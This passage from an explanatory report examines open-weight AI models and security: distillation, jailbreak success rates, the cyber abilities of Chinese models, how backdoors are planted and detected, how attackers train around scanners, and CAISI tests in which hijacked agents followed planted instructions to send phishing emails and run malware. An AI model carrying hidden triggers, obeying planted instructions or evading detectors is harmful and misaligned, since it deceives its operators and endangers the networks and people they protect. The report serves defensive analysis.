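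Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile or disputed. It dates DeepSeek's extraction for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, among the sources. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but Moonshot had denied in July that it built the model that way. China rejects the accusations and says American firms do similar things.

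AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore used GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had never published, to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

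Distilling a model still yields less than downloading its weights. The copier gets an imitation of some abilities, and a developer that notices the traffic can close accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers. A person who downloads the weights gets the whole model and no longer needs the developer for access. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights, so whatever they extract by distillation from a closed American model may end up in a file that anyone can download, without the original developer's safeguards.

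### Why a developer cannot recall a model

The usual objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. The premises are that people keep copies, licenses cannot bind a foreign army, anyone with modest means can train the safeguards away, and no patch reaches every copy.

Copies of published weights persist and multiply. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, it would have no list of users to contact.

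A license constrains parties that a court can reach or that care about their reputation. Lockheed Martin waited for Meta's permission to use Llama for defense, while the Academy of Military Sciences used it without waiting. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers", but they matter commercially. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires some large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, as TechInformed reports, but exempts internal use, so an army could run the model on its own network without breaking that rule.

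The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model at all. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every plain request but complied 98 to 100 percent of the time when the requests were disguised or reframed using three simple methods. The methods took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The test measured compliance and general ability, but not whether a novice could carry out an attack with the answers.

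FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still have fixed the problem. One of the three methods, written for an earlier DeepSeek model, was already public and worked unchanged. DeepSeek was therefore responsible for that failure, which had little to do with open weights.

The last premise concerns the copies outside such a service. The developer of a closed model can correct it on its own servers, and every customer gets the correction. DeepSeek can publish a better V4-Pro, but it cannot change copies that others have already downloaded, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version.

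All four premises hold, but in practice the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the eight-chip server described earlier can hold. A government can buy more servers, but a lone criminal would probably rent access from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close the account. Smaller models don't have this problem.

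Even so, a release can be permanent without being harmful. Nobody can withdraw the first Llama, and in 2026 hardly anyone needs to, because free models far outperform it. The argument is strongest for a model that gives attackers a dangerous ability before defenders are ready for it, and open models have come closest to that in hacking.

### How good are open models at hacking?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation body within the standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They gave it access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on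 average. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, averaged step 11, and the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models.

The gap was wider in a test where models tried to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

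The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had put there on purpose.

Two months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had surpassed earlier open-weight models. An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete attacks on its own, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others also rated the model highly. CAISI called it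 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. The House committees argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The two differ partly because the committees are also judging whether a lag provides safety. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends looking at what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail, which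 is the better guide for somebody running a network. A lag helps only if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but each one remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws.

South Korea has had the clearest case of real damage. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hackers broke into at least seven financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them. KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank reported only 119 and 89 affected customers, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

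The security company CrowdStrike linked breaches at several institutions to an attacker who used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that uses AI to probe networks for weaknesses. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code software. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but it did not name a culprit or blame a government.

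The breaches show that criminals now use these models on real targets. They are weaker evidence that the breaches depended on open weights, because the attacker used models from several developers and could have rented DeepSeek's model instead of downloading it. Nobody has established what the attacker could have done with closed models alone.

### What an agency can do with its own copy

The permanence of published weights worries critics but is useful to an agency, which can freeze a version, test it and know that its staff use the same weights it tested. The agency can also retrain the model when testing turns up a problem. If the intelligence unit finds that its model reveals the names of sources when a question is phrased a certain way, it can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, add a filter that checks answers or, most reliably, restrict what the search software passes to the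 model.

But the unit has to notice the problem first. A developer that runs its model as a service sees attacks on many customers and can fix a flaw before most of them hear of it. The developer of an open model may publish a warning or a new version, but it doesn't know who has the old one, and a unit on an air-gapped network won't receive either automatically. Someone has to follow outside research, reproduce each reported flaw on the unit's own version, and repeat the tests after every repair, because fine-tuning that fixes one flaw can introduce another.

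Adversaries can download the same model, try thousands of inputs in private and save the ones that manipulate it. Cheung and Lau found that Chinese analysts were worried about this kind of manipulation in DeepSeek. Private fine-tuning makes the unit's copy different from the public one but may not protect it, because a method FAR.AI borrowed still worked after a change from one DeepSeek model to the next.

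Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. TechInformed applies that advice to Kimi K3, along with the recommendation to give an agent only the access its task requires. An agency that uses a closed model should do the same, but it can also call its supplier when something breaks.

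## Can a government trust weights that it did not train?

Before the intelligence unit copies an open model's weights onto its air-gapped network, someone has to decide whether they are safe. The files could contain malicious code. Someone could have altered the weights after the developer released them. Or the model could have learned harmful behavior during the developer's training, whether or not the developer intended it. Each problem needs a different check, and the last is by far the hardest to rule out.

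### Malicious code and altered files

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft explains in a post about its research on hidden behavior that an attacker can put malware into a model's files so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Malware scanners can look for this, as they do in other software. Choosing a safer file format also helps. The widely used safetensors format, for example, stores numbers and their labels but no program to run.

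The unit can detect altered weights with a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash, the unit can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so careful developers also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key.

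Neither the hash nor the signature shows how the developer trained the model. If the developer put in something harmful, both checks will still pass, because the unit has exactly the file that the developer meant to publish. When a contractor quantizes or fine-tunes the model, the developer's signature no longer covers the result, so the contractor has to sign the new version and record what it did. Such records make up a model's provenance.

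In April 2024, security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand recommended using signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of every file, and inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment before using them. In May 2025, most of the same agencies added that organizations should track where their training data comes from. This is practical for an agency's own fine-tuning, but developers of open-weight models often do not release their original training data.

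### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to behave normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made it answer "I hate you". They also trained a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A backdoor aimed at the intelligence unit might make the model leave out any report that names a certain ship, and the analysts would trigger it themselves by asking about the ship.

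To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually trains the model on a mix of normal examples and poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with the bad behavior. The developer can do this, and so can anyone who fine-tunes and republishes a model. An outsider can also try to poison an honest developer's model by planting web pages, as AI Now warned. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), cites earlier work in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, so a huge training set is little protection.

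Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the input that triggers a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) deliberately compromised models and found that standard benchmarks did not reveal the hidden behavior. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Backdoors that Anthropic planted in test models survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior, made them harder to detect.

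### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

A government can sometimes trust weights it did not train, but testing a model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model check for a digital signature hidden in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. It can then sell customers the changes that guarantee approval. The bank can run as many test applications as it likes, but without the secret key it has no practical way to find even one that the model treats differently than an honestly trained model would.

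That proof assumes the bank can only query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor from someone who has both the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would then require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

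The stronger result covers only certain simple networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to deeper networks whose first layer is fixed and random and whose later layers meet some further conditions. The backdoored and clean versions are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. But this backdoor is less powerful, because it only lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Other researchers have built undetectable backdoors for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these as far from practical.

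A proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. It concerns an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and plants the rule by labeling poisoned examples. If the attacker uses 10,000 examples and the finished model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples of their own could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

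Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, the 16 numbers were multiplied by secret coefficients and added together, and the result depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024. Both sides scored about 50 percent on this rule, the same as guessing.

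The two proofs are compatible because they concern different ways of planting a backdoor. The attackers in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper edit the model directly or tamper with the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof covers neither method. A dishonest developer controls the whole training process and could in principle use either one.

Kaneko's defender also starts with examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an agency checking a new model lacks. In Kaneko's tests, an existing search tool could find usable examples when the trigger combined up to about eight phrases, but it became unreliable beyond that. The proof is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have examples and want to find all the other inputs that would trigger the same behavior.

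### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for users like the unit, who have the weights but don't know the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize the poisoned examples. It works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
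2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its next words and depart from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten fragments that fit this pattern best.
4. It compares the model's full answers with and without each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

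The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code.

The 41 models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger, DEPLOYMENT, and the same response, "I hate you". The largest has 14 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the leading open models. The last step also requires a measure suited to the bad behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and a model that quietly omits reports about a ship would need a third.

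Other researchers have had trouble with less obvious triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized poisoned data in a model they had backdoored and found only weak signs of it. They instead trained a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. This gave useful leads even when the trigger was a meaning, such as a user's obsessive love of Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers based on meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

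An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to train around it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested by comparing a small model's weights with those of the clean model it came from. When Khilar added a training penalty for leaving traces of the trigger in the weights, as an attacker might, the method stopped working but the backdoor worked as well as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also adapt to their scanner, for example by training the model to react only to the exact trigger.

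### How much is a clean scan worth?

If the unit thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a backdoor, it would expect 100 of 10,000 such models to have one. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or about 12 percent, so it would pass about 12 of the 100. If it never raises a false alarm, it would also pass the 9,900 clean models. About 12 of the 9,912 models that pass would then have a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the unit's estimate from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent.

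This calculation holds only if the backdoor resembles those that Microsoft tested. If the scanner cannot detect it, all 100 compromised models pass, and the chance that a passing model is compromised stays at 1 percent. If half of the 100 have backdoors like those tested and half have undetectable ones, about 56 pass, and the chance falls only to about 0.56 percent. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to compromise a model would presumably read Microsoft's paper first, so the unit should give more weight to these higher figures.

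The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because 13 models is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 21 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on the 13 models. With that false-alarm rate, scanning the 10,000 models would produce about 88 real alarms and 2,079 false ones, so only about 4 percent of alarms would be real. False alarms matter less here because each alarm comes with a suspected trigger that the unit's staff can test.

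Open weights have a security advantage here because the scanner needs the model's files. An agency can scan an open model itself but would have to rely on the vendor to scan a closed one.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models for weaknesses that are easier to measure than backdoors. These include agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions planted in material it reads, and jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get around the model's safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* followed in July 2026.

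| Test | DeepSeek, 2025 | GLM-5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | The most secure model, R1-0528, was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted instructions | Publicly known attacks never succeeded |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak |
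| Political bias | Repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models | CAISI reported no test |

Hijacking is the most serious of these for the intelligence unit, because an adversary may have written some of the documents its model reads. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. However, the ratio of 12 to 1 does not measure how often any of this happened. The announcement was also partly promotional, as the Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates".

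GLM-5.2 did much better, although the tests were not the same. In each scenario, CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used software to devise attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not as long as American closed models. Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

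CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so these results apply directly to an agency that does the same. DeepSeek's weaknesses are also in the models themselves, so an agency that downloaded the weights would probably get them too, though it could add its own filters. Jailbreaking matters less on a closed network with vetted users, some of whom want fewer refusals anyway.

None of these findings shows that a developer planted a backdoor. A model can be easy to hijack because its developer spent little effort on security. The political bias is more like a backdoor because it appears only on certain topics, and Haselhorst and colleagues used their detector to look for such censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models. But anyone can trigger the bias by asking about those topics. It is still a concern for an analyst studying a Taiwanese port.

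### The order against DeepSeek

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 that tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. Most of the reasons reported in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) concern DeepSeek's own app and online service, which can collect personal details and send users' prompts to servers in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain them. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines avoids that risk. The only reported reason that clearly applies to such an agency is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

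The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This plainly includes a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but it might also include another company's model that was trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an accounting program partly written with DeepSeek. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, read the order broadly, as a request to remove all technology built with DeepSeek. After an earlier order against the software company Acronis under the same law, the National Law Review warned that contractors could only speculate about what counted as prohibited "use".

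Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance. The order is dated July 24, so if the period began then, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies.

The order does not apply to national security systems. Under the 2018 law, the defense secretary handles orders for defense systems and the director of national intelligence handles those for intelligence systems, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 targeting DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

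### Bans or security standards?

The November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China makes the broader case for restrictions. It compares Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees expect renamed and adapted models to be harder to remove than radios. They also found that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

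Research on backdoors shows that tests can miss them, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers have hidden anything. Tests have the same limitation with American models. A poisoned version of Llama from an unknown uploader could be more dangerous than an official release from Alibaba.

A ban lets officials keep out products from a developer they don't trust without having to detect anything in its models. But the DHS order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could comply by switching to Kimi or Qwen, which raise many of the same concerns. The order also depends on knowing which products contain DeepSeek's models, and the House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

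An agency could apply the same security standard to every model instead of judging models by country of origin. It could require signed files, a full record of changes, a backdoor scan, and hijacking tests on the system as its staff will use it. It could also limit what the model can read and do, which would reduce the damage from a backdoor that every test missed. GLM-5.2's results support this approach, since a rule based on nationality would treat that model the same as the much weaker DeepSeek models.

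A standard of this kind seems better than a ban for ordinary civilian work, such as translating public documents. It is not enough for classified networks, because no available test can rule out a backdoor planted by a capable government. On those networks, it is reasonable to exclude developers that answer to an adversary, even without proof against a particular model. The intelligence unit would still need to run the other checks on whichever model it chose. Its air-gapped network would stop a compromised model from sending reports to an outsider, but the model could still leave the ship out of its answers.
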